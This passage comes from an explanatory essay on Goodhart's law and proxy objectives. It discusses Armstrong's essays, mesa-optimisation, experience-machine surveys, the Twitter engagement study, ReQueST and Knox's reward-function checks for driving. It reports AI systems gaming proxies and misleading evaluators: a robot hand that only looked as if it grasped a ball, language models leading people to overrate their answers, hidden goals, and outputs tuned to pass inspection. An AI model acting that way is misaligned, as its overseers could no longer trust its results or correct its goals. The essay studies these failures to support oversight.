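He is also wary of the answers people give. They underestimate how unsure they are, so he would be more cautious than they ask him to be, starting with small changes and getting their reactions before making larger ones. He is better than they are at finding new options, so he may come to describe those options in ways that win them over, even without meaning to, because people choose attractive descriptions more often. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* discusses an extreme case, in which someone searches a huge number of possible worlds for the one that best passes human inspection. The search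 may find a "marketing world", which is extremely appealing to inspectors but may be terrible in every other way.

The cancer example depends heavily on the follow-up records. If the hospital tracked patients for five years, a laser treatment that caused fatal tumours after ten would keep every feature in the table close to normal throughout the tracking period. A tester who does this exercise for a real medical system should ask how long the records run and what they leave out.

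### When the proxy is still the best guide

This caution has a drawback, since a surgeon who only ever uses a scalpel leaves some patients with cancer that a laser would have removed. It would therefore be useful to know when a system should simply maximise its proxy. *The reverse Goodhart problem* distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that maximising a proxy achieves less than maximising the true objective would, which is trivially true. The second is that optimising the proxy hard eventually makes things worse, and whether this happens depends on the objective.

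*All I know is Goodhart*, another of Armstrong's essays, expresses this in symbols. Let V be the proxy, U the true objective and W the unknown difference between them, so that U = V + W. If the system assigns each possible W the same probability as −W, the differences cancel out on average and the system should maximise V. In the following example, W matters only for the most extreme of three policies, where it is equally likely to be −12 or +12.

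| Policy | Proxy V | True value if W is −12 | True value if W is +12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Extreme | 10 | −2 | 22 | 10 |

On this information, the extreme policy is best. But people who worry about Goodhart's law usually believe, more specifically, that maximising the proxy would leave them worse off than the default. If they tell the system this, it can rule out W = +12, since the extreme policy would be worth 22 in that case and the default only 2. With W = −12, the moderate policy is best.

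Armstrong's example is a nail factory, where V is the number of straight pieces of metal produced and U is the number of real nails. A powerful system that maximised V would take over more and more of the world's metal and make hardly any nails. An objective that differed from V in the opposite direction would reward metal pieces and penalise nails, which nobody wants. He notes that the belief rules out more objectives when the system is more powerful, because the higher V can go, the larger the hidden loss must be for the result to be worse than the default.

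Readers of the essay pointed out that this settles little. One objected that the system could choose a different policy that scores almost as highly and is just as harmful. In the table, a fourth policy with a V of 9 and an unknown W would look better than the moderate one. Armstrong agrees that the belief is not enough to find a good objective.

Another reader showed that knowing the proxy leaves something out is also not enough for the system to work out when to stop. Suppose people value x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so nobody has noticed that it matters. They start with x at 2, for a value of 22, and tell a system to raise x. When x reaches 10, the value is 30 and people are pleased. But x and y draw on a shared resource and cannot add up to more than 20. If the system pushes x to 20, y falls to 0 and the value drops to 20, below where it started. If the resource were unlimited, the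 system should keep raising x, and if it had been fully used from the beginning, even the first step would have done harm. The system cannot work out which of these situations it is in from knowing only that the proxy is incomplete.

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, asks when a system can safely maximise its best guess. He imagines a robot on the middle square of three. People want it to spend its turns on either the left square or the right one, and the robot gives "left" a probability of 50.1%. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, ignoring the possibility of "right" even though it is only 0.2 percentage points less likely.

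Armstrong argues that even someone who wants "right" should have accepted the policy in advance, when they did not know which side would come out as more probable, though the result looks like a typical Goodhart failure. Over 100 turns, the robot had an even chance of spending nearly all of them on the right or none, an average of about 50. If it instead shuttled back and forth, it would spend half its time on the middle square and only about 25 turns on the right.

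He concludes that people need not unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold:

1. The system weighs all the candidate objectives by their probability, instead of following the likeliest one. If one candidate has a 40% chance, and two others with 30% each favour a different action, that action has a 60% chance of being right.
2. The true objective is among the candidates, and the system does not mark it down, for example because it is complicated.
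3. The candidates share a common scale. Otherwise a candidate with a 1% chance of being right that can reach 1,000 points will outweigh one with a 99% chance that can only reach 1.
4. If the true objective has diminishing returns, the system takes this into account.

The last condition explains much of why the robot's behaviour seems wrong. People rarely want one thing without limit, and a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would not be as good as one with both. Armstrong gives the robot mildly diminishing returns, so that another turn on a square it has already used n times is worth 1/(log n + 1). After ten turns on the left square, the next is worth about 0.3. If the robot also slightly prefers earlier rewards, its best policy is to keep going back to both squares. In the essay's discussion, a reader replies that the exact rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer,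 and that a wrong rate could cause a milder form of the same problem.

Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to meet. Designers usually work with a few simple proxies, and the true objective may not be among them, in which case no weighting will find it. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* shows that even a system that allows for missing values may neglect them. In one simulation, the system is given five variables that people care about and assigns each of many others a one in ten chance of mattering. It puts some effort into raising most of the others, but leaves the "stiff" ones barely above zero. Armstrong considers this a poor result because the stiff variables very probably include something people value.

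When the conditions fail, the damage depends on whether one action can partly satisfy each candidate objective. Suppose the robot can also reach a square that is worth 0.7 if people want "left" and 0.5 if they want "right". Its average value is about 0.60, against 0.50 for the left square, so the robot goes there and partly satisfies people whichever they want. If satisfying one objective harms the other, a small error in the probabilities can send the robot to the wrong extreme.

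The robot example assumes that the system cannot learn any more about what people want. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed this out in the discussion and added that if the system can learn more, maximising its current best guess is almost always a worse choice. Armstrong agreed. In that case, the robot between the squares would do better to spend a few turns asking, like the AI in the maze.

### Borrowed concepts

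Armstrong's series treats AIs as if they were people, but he opens it by warning that this can mislead researchers about how the systems work, hide some of the ways they can fail, and make researchers believe they understand more than they do. He thinks the method can still produce useful ideas, but only if people check that the ideas apply to real systems. He is particularly worried about bringing his own knowledge of human values into the examples.

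A reader of the first essay objected that it relied on human concepts. The imagined classifier divides a photograph into "metal with knobs" and "flexed arms" because that is how a person would divide it. A real network might use hundreds of edge detectors, or split the image into a forearm, some knobs and a hand around a handle. To recognize a dumbbell partly covered by fingers, the classifier may need to represent that objects can hide one another, and perhaps that they sit in three-dimensional space. This is so obvious to a person that they build it into the imagined AI automatically.

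Armstrong answered that this might be a good criticism in general, and might apply better to the third essay, but did not apply to the first. He had chosen the two labels to make the example easy to follow. The important thing was that the classifier could detect an unusual image, and for that the image has to differ from the training photographs only in ways the classifier can measure.

This answer is only partly convincing. The reader replied that a system can detect unusual images in a way that suits people only if its standard for "unusual" resembles theirs. A network may classify a photograph taken in strange light as very unusual when a person would find it ordinary, and it may treat the bare arm as ordinary if it learned arms and dumbbells as a single pattern. The reader still saw some value in the exercise. The imagined AI will inevitably inherit some human abilities, and researchers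 can try to identify them and build them into real systems.

Armstrong was right that the third essay is more vulnerable. His rule excludes acid because survival and gratitude are on his list of features, but he admits that a real system's features probably won't be so easy to put into words. Suppose a hospital's system records only how soon the bed is free and how much further treatment the patient needs. Acid would score very well on both, so preserving those features would not protect anyone. Systems trained on large amounts of human writing probably have concepts closer to survival and pain than a classifier trained only on photographs does, but testers still have to find out whether those concepts affect the systems' behavior.

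### The director and the budget

The fourth essay moves from a system's knowledge to its goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimisation" for the case in which a trained model is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve some goal. Training selects such a model for its results and does not set its goal directly, so the model may pursue a different goal from the one its designers trained it on.

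Armstrong compares himself in this position to the director of a company division. Management has told him to make as many widgets as his budget allows, which is a proxy for what the company needs. As controls, it cuts his budget for the next year if he underspends, reprimands him if he overspends, and fires him if he overspends too often.

He then considers three directors. An aligned director wants what the company wants. A controlled director wants to make widgets while keeping management informed and in charge. The third wants what the company wants and also wants management to stay in control. The three directors often behave differently once they are clever enough to see where the widget target goes wrong.

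| Situation | Aligned | Controlled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has made all the widgets possible with 90% of the budget, and will need 90% next year | Spends no more | Spends no more | Spends no more |
| Has made all the widgets possible with 90% of the budget, but will need 100% next year | Wastes the other 10% to avoid a cut | Unclear | Probably wastes the other 10% |
| Has spent the whole budget in a year when widgets are unusually valuable to the company | Overspends | Spends no more | Overspends |

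The controlled director's choice in the second row depends on whether he can explain it to management. If he can report that he needs a full budget next year, he will probably spend the remaining money and tell management why. If he can't, he may leave it unspent so that management gets accurate information from the accounts.

To management, an aligned director who wastes money or overspends looks just like a disloyal one. Both would say they did it for the company. Having aligned directors makes disloyal ones harder to detect, because disloyal directors can benefit from copying the honest signals of aligned ones. Even a controlled director is not always honest. If management expects every director to inflate budget requests by 10%, he inflates his too, because an accurate request would mislead them.

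Armstrong thinks aligned systems are generally better than merely controlled ones, but when management is unsure what it has, he favours a director who is both. Such a director gives up some of what the company wants to keep management in control, which makes a disaster less likely. Mistaking a controlled director for an aligned one is dangerous because management then approves his strange decisions, assuming he understands the company's interests better than it does.

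Unlike the earlier examples, where the AI lacked information about people, the problem here is that people lack information about the AI. Armstrong could imagine meaning well but couldn't prove it to management, and a tester who imagines meaning well learns nothing about a real system's motives. The exercise might convince a hospital that a well-meaning system would choose the laser if it had long follow-up records, a list of the features patients care about and a way to ask questions. The hospital would then know what to provide. But a system that pursued only a high score might also choose the laser as long as doctors were watching.

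A bad result is easier to interpret. If a well-meaning person in the maze has to guess between the blue door and the red window, the training runs don't contain the answer. A real system can then choose correctly only by luck, unless it has learned the answer from somewhere else.

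## Asking people whether they want what the proxy produces

A tester who imagines being the system still has to guess what other people would think of the result. Often the tester can instead show or describe to the people affected an outcome that scores well on the proxy, and ask whether they want it.

The best-known question of this kind is about pleasure. Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. If hedonism is true, the balance of pleasure over pain is an exact measure of how good a life is, not just a useful proxy. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick challenged hedonism with a thought experiment called the experience machine.

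Nozick asks whether you would connect to a machine that gives you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and believe the experiences were really happening. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his later version, from 1989, which closes some loopholes. In that version, you would connect for the rest of your life and forget having chosen to. Everyone else can connect too, so you need not stay behind to help them.

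Nozick expected most people to refuse. If they turn down a more pleasant life, they seem to care about something besides pleasure, which Nozick thought was contact with reality. The encyclopedia points out that a refusal can't prove that reality is good for people, since most people could be wrong about what is good for them. It treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which fails if something else explains the refusals better. A proxy test only has to show what people want, since that is the true objective, but the tester still needs to know why they refused.

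In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's offer to 79 first-year students and asked them to explain their choice. Of these, 66 (84%) chose reality. According to the encyclopedia, about a third of those who refused had set aside part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people. In a 2018 study by Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored part of the story or added something to it, compared with 39% of other people.

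### Reversing the offer

Researchers can test why people refuse the machine by changing their starting point. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine that they had spent their whole lives in the machine and could now leave. He used three versions of the story, with 24 students for each. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

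The Monaco result is surprising because half the students stayed, even though leaving offered both reality and what sounds like a very pleasant life. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. If this bias also makes people refuse Nozick's machine, their refusal is not evidence that they value reality.

The bias can be large. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites research suggesting that people value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. Suppose someone cares only about pleasure, and their real life is worth 100 while the machine offers 150. They count the loss of their real life double, as 200, and refuse the machine. If they had started in the machine with a life worth 100, the same weighting would lead them to turn down a real life in Monaco worth 150. The paper also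 describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10% swapped, although swapping was free.

De Brigard's groups were small. The difference between 54% and 50% is one student, which is too small to show that Monaco made reality less attractive. He also never tested Nozick's original offer, so the comparison between entering the machine and leaving it depends on the answers of Weijers's students.

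Another explanation for staying is that someone who leaves the machine also loses everyone they know. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested how much this matters. He offered 140 American adults a permanent place in a machine that would give them enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42% said they should accept. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, 68% said they should accept.

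Both versions offered simulated friends, but they differed in whether any real friends remained outside. This suggests that some of what looks like status quo bias is attachment to particular people. A tester shouldn't discard such an answer as a mistake, because it shows something people want that a pleasure score leaves out.

### Boris

Weijers had also tried to remove status quo bias from the question. In his 2013 survey, students advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had been in the machine. Since Boris had lived in both, neither option was his status quo. About 55% of the students said the machine was the best choice for him.

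Weijers built up to this version in steps. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story raised the share of people choosing the machine by about 16 percentage points. Asking people about a stranger instead of themselves added about 12 points, and saying that the stranger had already lived both inside and outside the machine added about 12 more.

However, Boris could expect a much more enjoyable life in the machine, so even someone who values both pleasure and reality might recommend it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 now said that he should choose reality.

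According to the encyclopedia, Rowland's failure to let participants answer that the two lives were equally good is a serious flaw. It looks less serious given the participants' written explanations, which show that only one of the 73 would have chosen that option. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

A better objection is that Boris gave up no pleasure by choosing reality. Even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality when the pleasure is equal, in case they are wrong. Rowland's survey therefore supports the claim that reality has some value, but not that it has much. The survey is still evidence against pleasure as a proxy in the strictest sense of matching, which requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes with the same score.

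Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people answer these questions by weighing trade-offs, and that their answers don't directly reveal what they find valuable. He also dislikes the forced choice between two boxes because it hides how uncertain people are. The trade-offs are useful to a tester, who could measure them with a survey that keeps Boris's real life fixed and makes the machine gradually more enjoyable until people change their advice. The point at which they switch would show roughly how much pleasure they would give up for reality.

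It is less clear how far to trust an imagined choice. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill in a 2018 study, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. This may be a different question, since the pill changes how people feel without putting them in a false world. Weijers argues that people's intuitions draw on the closest experiences they have had, so someone who has only known machines that break may judge a perfect machine by those. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds aversion to risk as a possible influence and looks at virtual environments such as Second Life, where people have already found meaning in simulated experiences. Questions about outcomes people have lived with should be more reliable than questions about hypothetical ones.

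### Asking Twitter users about their posts

Social media allows this kind of test because users see what the proxy produces every day. Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user was to reply, share a post, watch a video or linger for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked users whether they wanted the posts this ranking chose for them.

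The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, while covering the screen so the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. They then shuffled the two sets together and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

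The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the recent ones in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers about the recent tweets varied.

| What users reported | Algorithm's tweets compared with recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
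| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The two bottom rows are the test of the proxy. If the answers followed a bell curve, these results would mean that users preferred the algorithm's tweet to a recent one in about 52% of random pairs, and in about 45% of pairs of political tweets. This is only a rough approximation, because users could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it clearly raised the proxy, but it barely improved on the simple feed overall and did worse on politics.

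The recent tweets are a reasonable estimate of what users would have seen without the algorithm, but over time the algorithm affects which accounts people follow and what kinds of tweets they write. If it encourages angry tweets, some of them will appear in the recent feed too, and the comparison will understate its effect.

The study has other limits. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Each one answered questions about roughly twenty tweets, so some may have got tired, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. People also use Twitter differently when they don't have to rate every tweet. And the study measured participants' reactions on particular days, so it can't show whether the effect on their opinions of the other side lasted.

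Milli and colleagues then tried using the answers as a new proxy. They ranked each person's tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger and more happiness than the algorithm's. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

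A feed can give each user what they ask for and still have effects that other people would object to. The researchers partly fixed this by ranking less hostile tweets first when a user wanted several tweets equally. That version greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. But the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and half of those came from the engagement ranking. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

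### Asking before anything happens

Milli and colleagues could only ask about posts that the algorithm had already selected. Asking afterwards is too late for a system that could do serious damage the first time it finds a loophole. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes ReQueST, a method in which a program makes up behaviour for people to judge before any system carries it out. ReQueST learns its reward function from these judgements, but an engineer can also use comparisons between outcomes to check a reward function written by hand.

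The method repeats three steps:

1. The program creates four imaginary trajectories. It looks for one that the current reward model scores very highly, one that it scores very low, one that it is unsure about and one that is unlike the earlier examples.
2. A person labels each step of each trajectory.
3. The program adds the labels to its data and fits the reward model to them again. It actually fits several versions of the model, and disagreement between them is a sign of uncertainty.

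When the model stops changing, the program returns it for use in training.

The high-scoring trajectory automates the search for behaviour E in the earlier table. If the reward model gives E a score of 10, the program can find it and show it to someone, even if nobody had thought of it. The person labels it as bad, and the corrected model no longer scores it highly. The low-scoring trajectory catches the opposite mistake, where the reward model gives a good behaviour a low score. A system trained on that model would avoid the behaviour, so people might otherwise never see it.

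A search for extreme scores could easily produce unrealistic trajectories, such as a car jumping from one road to another. The program therefore also models how likely each trajectory is. It picks the trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how well the trajectory suits the current search, p is its estimated probability and λ sets how much realism counts.

The choice of λ can change which behaviour the person sees. Suppose the program is looking for high scores and must choose between D, with a score of 4, and E, with a score of 10. D has a probability of about 0.14, whose natural logarithm is −2, and E has a probability of about 0.001, whose logarithm is −7. If λ is 1, D gets 4 − 2 = 2 and E gets 10 − 7 = 3, so the person sees E. If λ is 2, D gets 0 and E gets −4, so the person sees D. Any λ above 1.2 hides E, the dangerous behaviour, because it is unusual.

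Labelling one step at a time can also hide a problem. In the traffic simulation, a car that stands still beside an on-ramp for one second isn't obviously doing anything wrong. The harm comes from staying there while a queue builds up, and the person labelling the step has to know about the queue to label it correctly.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

A person's answer depends on what they think they are looking at. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared from the camera's angle to be holding it, so the evaluators rewarded the wrong behaviour. The paper also cites research in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into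 overrating the models' answers and programs.

They propose modeling what the evaluator believes and attaching the feedback to that belief. Suppose the hand grasps the ball in one outcome and hovers in front of it in another. Both look like a grasp, so the evaluator gives each 1 point. An ordinary reward model would learn that hovering is as good as grasping. If the designers know that the evaluator believed both were grasps, they can conclude that a grasp is worth 1 point and that the feedback doesn't show how much hovering is worth.

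The designers still don't know the value of hovering, so they need another observation. They might show the evaluator a video from the side, where the gap between the hand and the ball is visible. If the evaluator gives it 0 points, the designers know the value of both outcomes. They can then correct the misleading score for the first hovering video without asking the evaluator to watch it again.

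Lang and Forré's general theory works the same way. They describe each outcome by its features, such as "grasped" or "hovering", and assume that its value is the sum of the amount of each feature multiplied by how much the evaluator likes that feature. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but with the amounts the evaluator believes are present. The designers infer the evaluator's likes and dislikes from the ratings, then use them to calculate the value of what actually happened.

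In one example, a child called Alice gives ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 to four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Only one set of preferences fits these ratings, given how much of each feature the stories contain. Alice likes non-linear stories (2) and scary ones (1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2).

This doesn't always work. In another example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code, one of which has a security vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't notice. Because the evaluator never believes they are seeing a vulnerability, the ratings are compatible with any attitude to vulnerabilities, including liking them. Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice removes this ambiguity, even though they remain mistaken about the earlier one. In general, the ambiguity disappears if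 every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has believed they were seeing.

The method requires designers to know which features matter to the evaluator, how much of each feature is present in every outcome, and what the evaluator believes about every observation. They cannot infer those beliefs from the ratings, because behaviour alone does not determine a person's preferences. For example, an evaluator might see that the hand missed but give it a point for getting close. If the designers assumed the evaluator had seen a grasp, they would attribute the point to grasping and would not learn that the evaluator valued the near miss.

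Lang and Forré agree that nobody is likely to know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They show that a less precise model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data), which may already represent many of the concepts people use. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

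Knowing the real features may be the hardest requirement to meet. In a simulation, designers can look up the robot hand's position and see that it missed the ball. But if a system writes code that nobody fully understands, the designers may be no better able than the evaluator to find out whether it contains a vulnerability.

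## Checking a reward function on paper before training

When a reward function is a formula, anyone can calculate the return of an imagined trajectory and compare it with the returns of other trajectories. This takes minutes and can expose a bad proxy before anyone pays for training or puts a car on the road.

Knox and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and gradually changes its policy to earn a higher return. The researchers studied ten of the papers especially closely and wrote to the teams behind them for missing details.

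| Check | What the tester looks for | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of behaving instead of for its results, with no guarantee that they are harmless | Fault |
| 2. Preference orderings | Two trajectories that people would rank the other way round | Fault |
| 3. Indifference points | A level of risk that people would not accept | Fault |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained system that earns it extra reward | Fault |
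| 5. Missing outcomes | Something people care about that does not affect the score | Fault |
| 6. Redundant outcomes | Two parts of the score that measure the same thing | Warning |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Changes made to the reward function to get better results from a learning algorithm | Warning |
| 8. Incomplete description | Gaps in the written account of the task | Warning |

A warning is a reason to look more closely at the reward function, which may turn out to be fine. Knox and colleagues listed four faults and four warnings in their 2021 preprint, then moved missing outcomes from the warnings to the faults in the 2023 journal version.

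### Rewards for driving in the middle of the lane

Adding extra rewards as hints is called reward shaping. Designers do it because a system rewarded only at the end of a long task may learn very slowly. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* shows how shaping can go wrong, using the example of a robot that has to reach a goal square on a grid as quickly as possible. If the robot loses one point per step until it arrives, its return is minus the number of steps it took, so the fastest route gets the highest return.

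Suppose the designer instead gives the robot one point for every step towards the goal and nothing for other steps. A robot that starts three squares away earns 3 points by going straight there. If it steps back and forth for 100 steps, it earns 50, and it can keep earning points as long as it doesn't reach the goal.

One safe way to give such hints is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each square a number, Φ, and adds the change in Φ to the robot's reward at each step. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, a step toward the goal adds 1 point and a step away subtracts 1, so going back and forth adds nothing. Along any route, these extra rewards add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the extra reward becomes γΦ(next square) − Φ(current square).

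In 13 of the 19 papers in the driving survey, the reward function clearly rewarded means as well as outcomes, and in two more it arguably did. Some reward functions rewarded cars for overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles or steering straight at all times. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the real objective or discussed whether they changed which policy was best. One team did notice that its reward function, by encouraging a racing car to stay in the centre of the track, kept it from taking the best line.

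Rewards for real goals can conflict with each other, as shaping rewards can. A penalty for using fuel discourages a car from accelerating, even when it needs to accelerate to avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues still treat shaping differently, because people really do want to save fuel. If the weights are right, a car that saves fuel by risking a collision gets a lower total reward, so it has no reason to make that trade. Nobody wants a car to be in the centre of the lane for its own sake, so a car that gives up safety to stay there has gained nothing of value. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on the weights being right, which the next two checks test.

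### A crash or a parked car

If everyone concerned agrees that one car journey is better than another, the better journey should have the higher return. Knox says looking for exceptions to this rule is the most powerful way he knows to find a misaligned reward function.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers they reviewed gave enough detail to calculate both returns, and the crash had the higher return in seven of those nine.

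When a designer rewards progress, a car that crashes can easily score higher than one that stays parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 point for crashing on the fifth. It finishes with 3 points, while the parked car has 0. The crash penalty is too small to cancel the points the car earned before it.

Some published numbers are much more extreme. The reward function published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, gives a car 1 point for each metre of progress. Its penalty for collision damage is at most 0.00002 points. A car that drives 500 metres and then crashes therefore earns about 500 points, apart from small adjustments for speed and for leaving its lane. In Jianyu Chen and colleagues' reward function for city driving, a car travelling at 5 metres per second earns nearly 5 points every tenth of a second. A collision subtracts 10 points, about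 what the car earns in a fifth of a second.

If completing the journey scores highest, a well-trained car could learn to arrive safely on an easy road. But in thick fog the car may have no safe way to complete the journey, and its best options might be to risk a crash or stay parked. Under seven of the nine reward functions, setting off would score higher than staying parked, even if the car was certain to crash halfway.

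### How many crashes are worth a journey

A reward function can rank outcomes in the right order and still favor too much risk. In one of Knox's examples, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which is the right order. But a car that succeeds nine times out of ten and crashes otherwise has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it scores better than a parked car, even though most people would stay at home if they had a one in ten chance of crashing.

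The tester can calculate exactly how much risk a reward function allows. Let p be the chance of success at which driving and staying parked have the same average return. This is the indifference point, and it satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return. Rearranging the equation gives p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

Kilometres per crash are easier to judge than a probability. At the indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. The crash happens halfway through a trip, so it adds half a trip's distance. The distance per crash is therefore (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip.

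Suppose a trip is 10 km long, and the returns are 100 for success, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when the probability of success, p, is 100/200, or 0.5, which means one successful trip per crash. If the car covers 10 km on the successful trip and 5 km on the trip that ends in a crash, it crashes once per 15 km. Any car that crashes less often than this scores better by driving than by staying parked.

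Suppose people would accept only one crash per million kilometres. That requires about 100,000 successful trips for each crash. Since each successful trip is worth 100 points, the penalty for a crash has to be about 10 million points.

| Return for a crash | Distance per crash at the indifference point |
|---|---|
| −100 | 15 km |
| −1,000 | 105 km |
| −100,000 | 10,005 km |
| −10,000,000 | 1,000,005 km |

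A designer who chose a penalty of −1,000 because it looked severe would be wrong by a factor of nearly 10,000. The published reward functions contain errors like this. One of the two that scored the parked car above the crash, a function for crossing intersections, gave 1 point for a successful crossing and −10 for a collision. Ignoring its small time penalty, a car that crashed once for every ten successful crossings would score the same as a car that never set off.

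Knox and colleagues compared the nine reward functions with estimates of how often Americans crash. They used police-reported collisions for drivers aged 16 to 17, who crash most often per kilometre, and for drivers aged 50 to 60, who crash least often. They estimated the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying that age group's rate by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still score better than a parked car.

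These comparisons are rough, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. But the estimated crash rate for drunk teenagers would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the result. The United States allows 16-year-olds to drive and forbids drunk driving, so the highest crash rate it tolerates presumably lies between the rate for 16-year-olds and the rate for drunk teenagers.

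A designer could also set the penalty by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure agencies use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. If a completed 10 km trip is worth $20, a fatal crash offsets the value of 580,000 trips, and the indifference point is one fatal crash per 5.8 million km. Because the assumptions are visible, a regulator who finds that rate too high can say which figure to change.

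The method works for any task in which someone can avoid a gamble. The tester needs a safe default, a successful gamble and a failed one. In a video game, for example, a player might finish the level now or keep collecting points and risk running out of time.

Comparing gambles can also reveal faults unrelated to crashes. Suppose the reward equals the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway scores 0.5 per trip, and so, on average, does a taxi that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather commute in the second taxi. They suspect that passengers are worst off when a car leaves them far from both their starting point and their destination, although this depends on the purpose of the trip. Someone who urgently needs medicine from a pharmacy might want to get as close as possible, while someone going there for a snack might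 prefer to stay at home.

### Would the car ever move?

Very large crash penalties can keep a car from learning to drive. The car crashes often early in training, so if it loses 10 million points per crash, it may learn never to move. Staying still would be the right choice given how badly it drives, but without practice it would never improve. On this view, a reward function for training has to be lenient about crashes.

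Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or add carefully designed shaping rewards. They also point out that a designer who chose a lenient penalty would have to keep raising it as the car improved. Suppose a car crashes on one trip in ten, and success is worth 100. With a penalty of 500, its average return is 90 − 50 = 40, so it keeps driving. Once it crashes on only one trip in a thousand, the same penalty lowers its average return by only half a point, so becoming safer would barely raise that return.

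The researchers therefore suggest fixing the true penalty at the start and treating the leniency as temporary shaping. The penalty applied during training starts small and rises to its true value. I find this answer to the objection convincing because it separates what people want from what a beginner can learn from. However, they did not test it, and they list learning from a reward function that passes the first three checks as future work.

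A penalty that is correct on paper may also change before it reaches the system. Knox warns about clipping, in which a learning algorithm limits every reward to a fixed range. If a designer sets −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination, and the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, a collision subtracts only 1 point. The indifference point then moves from one crash per million successful trips to one crash per successful trip.

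### Gaps, overlaps and loopholes

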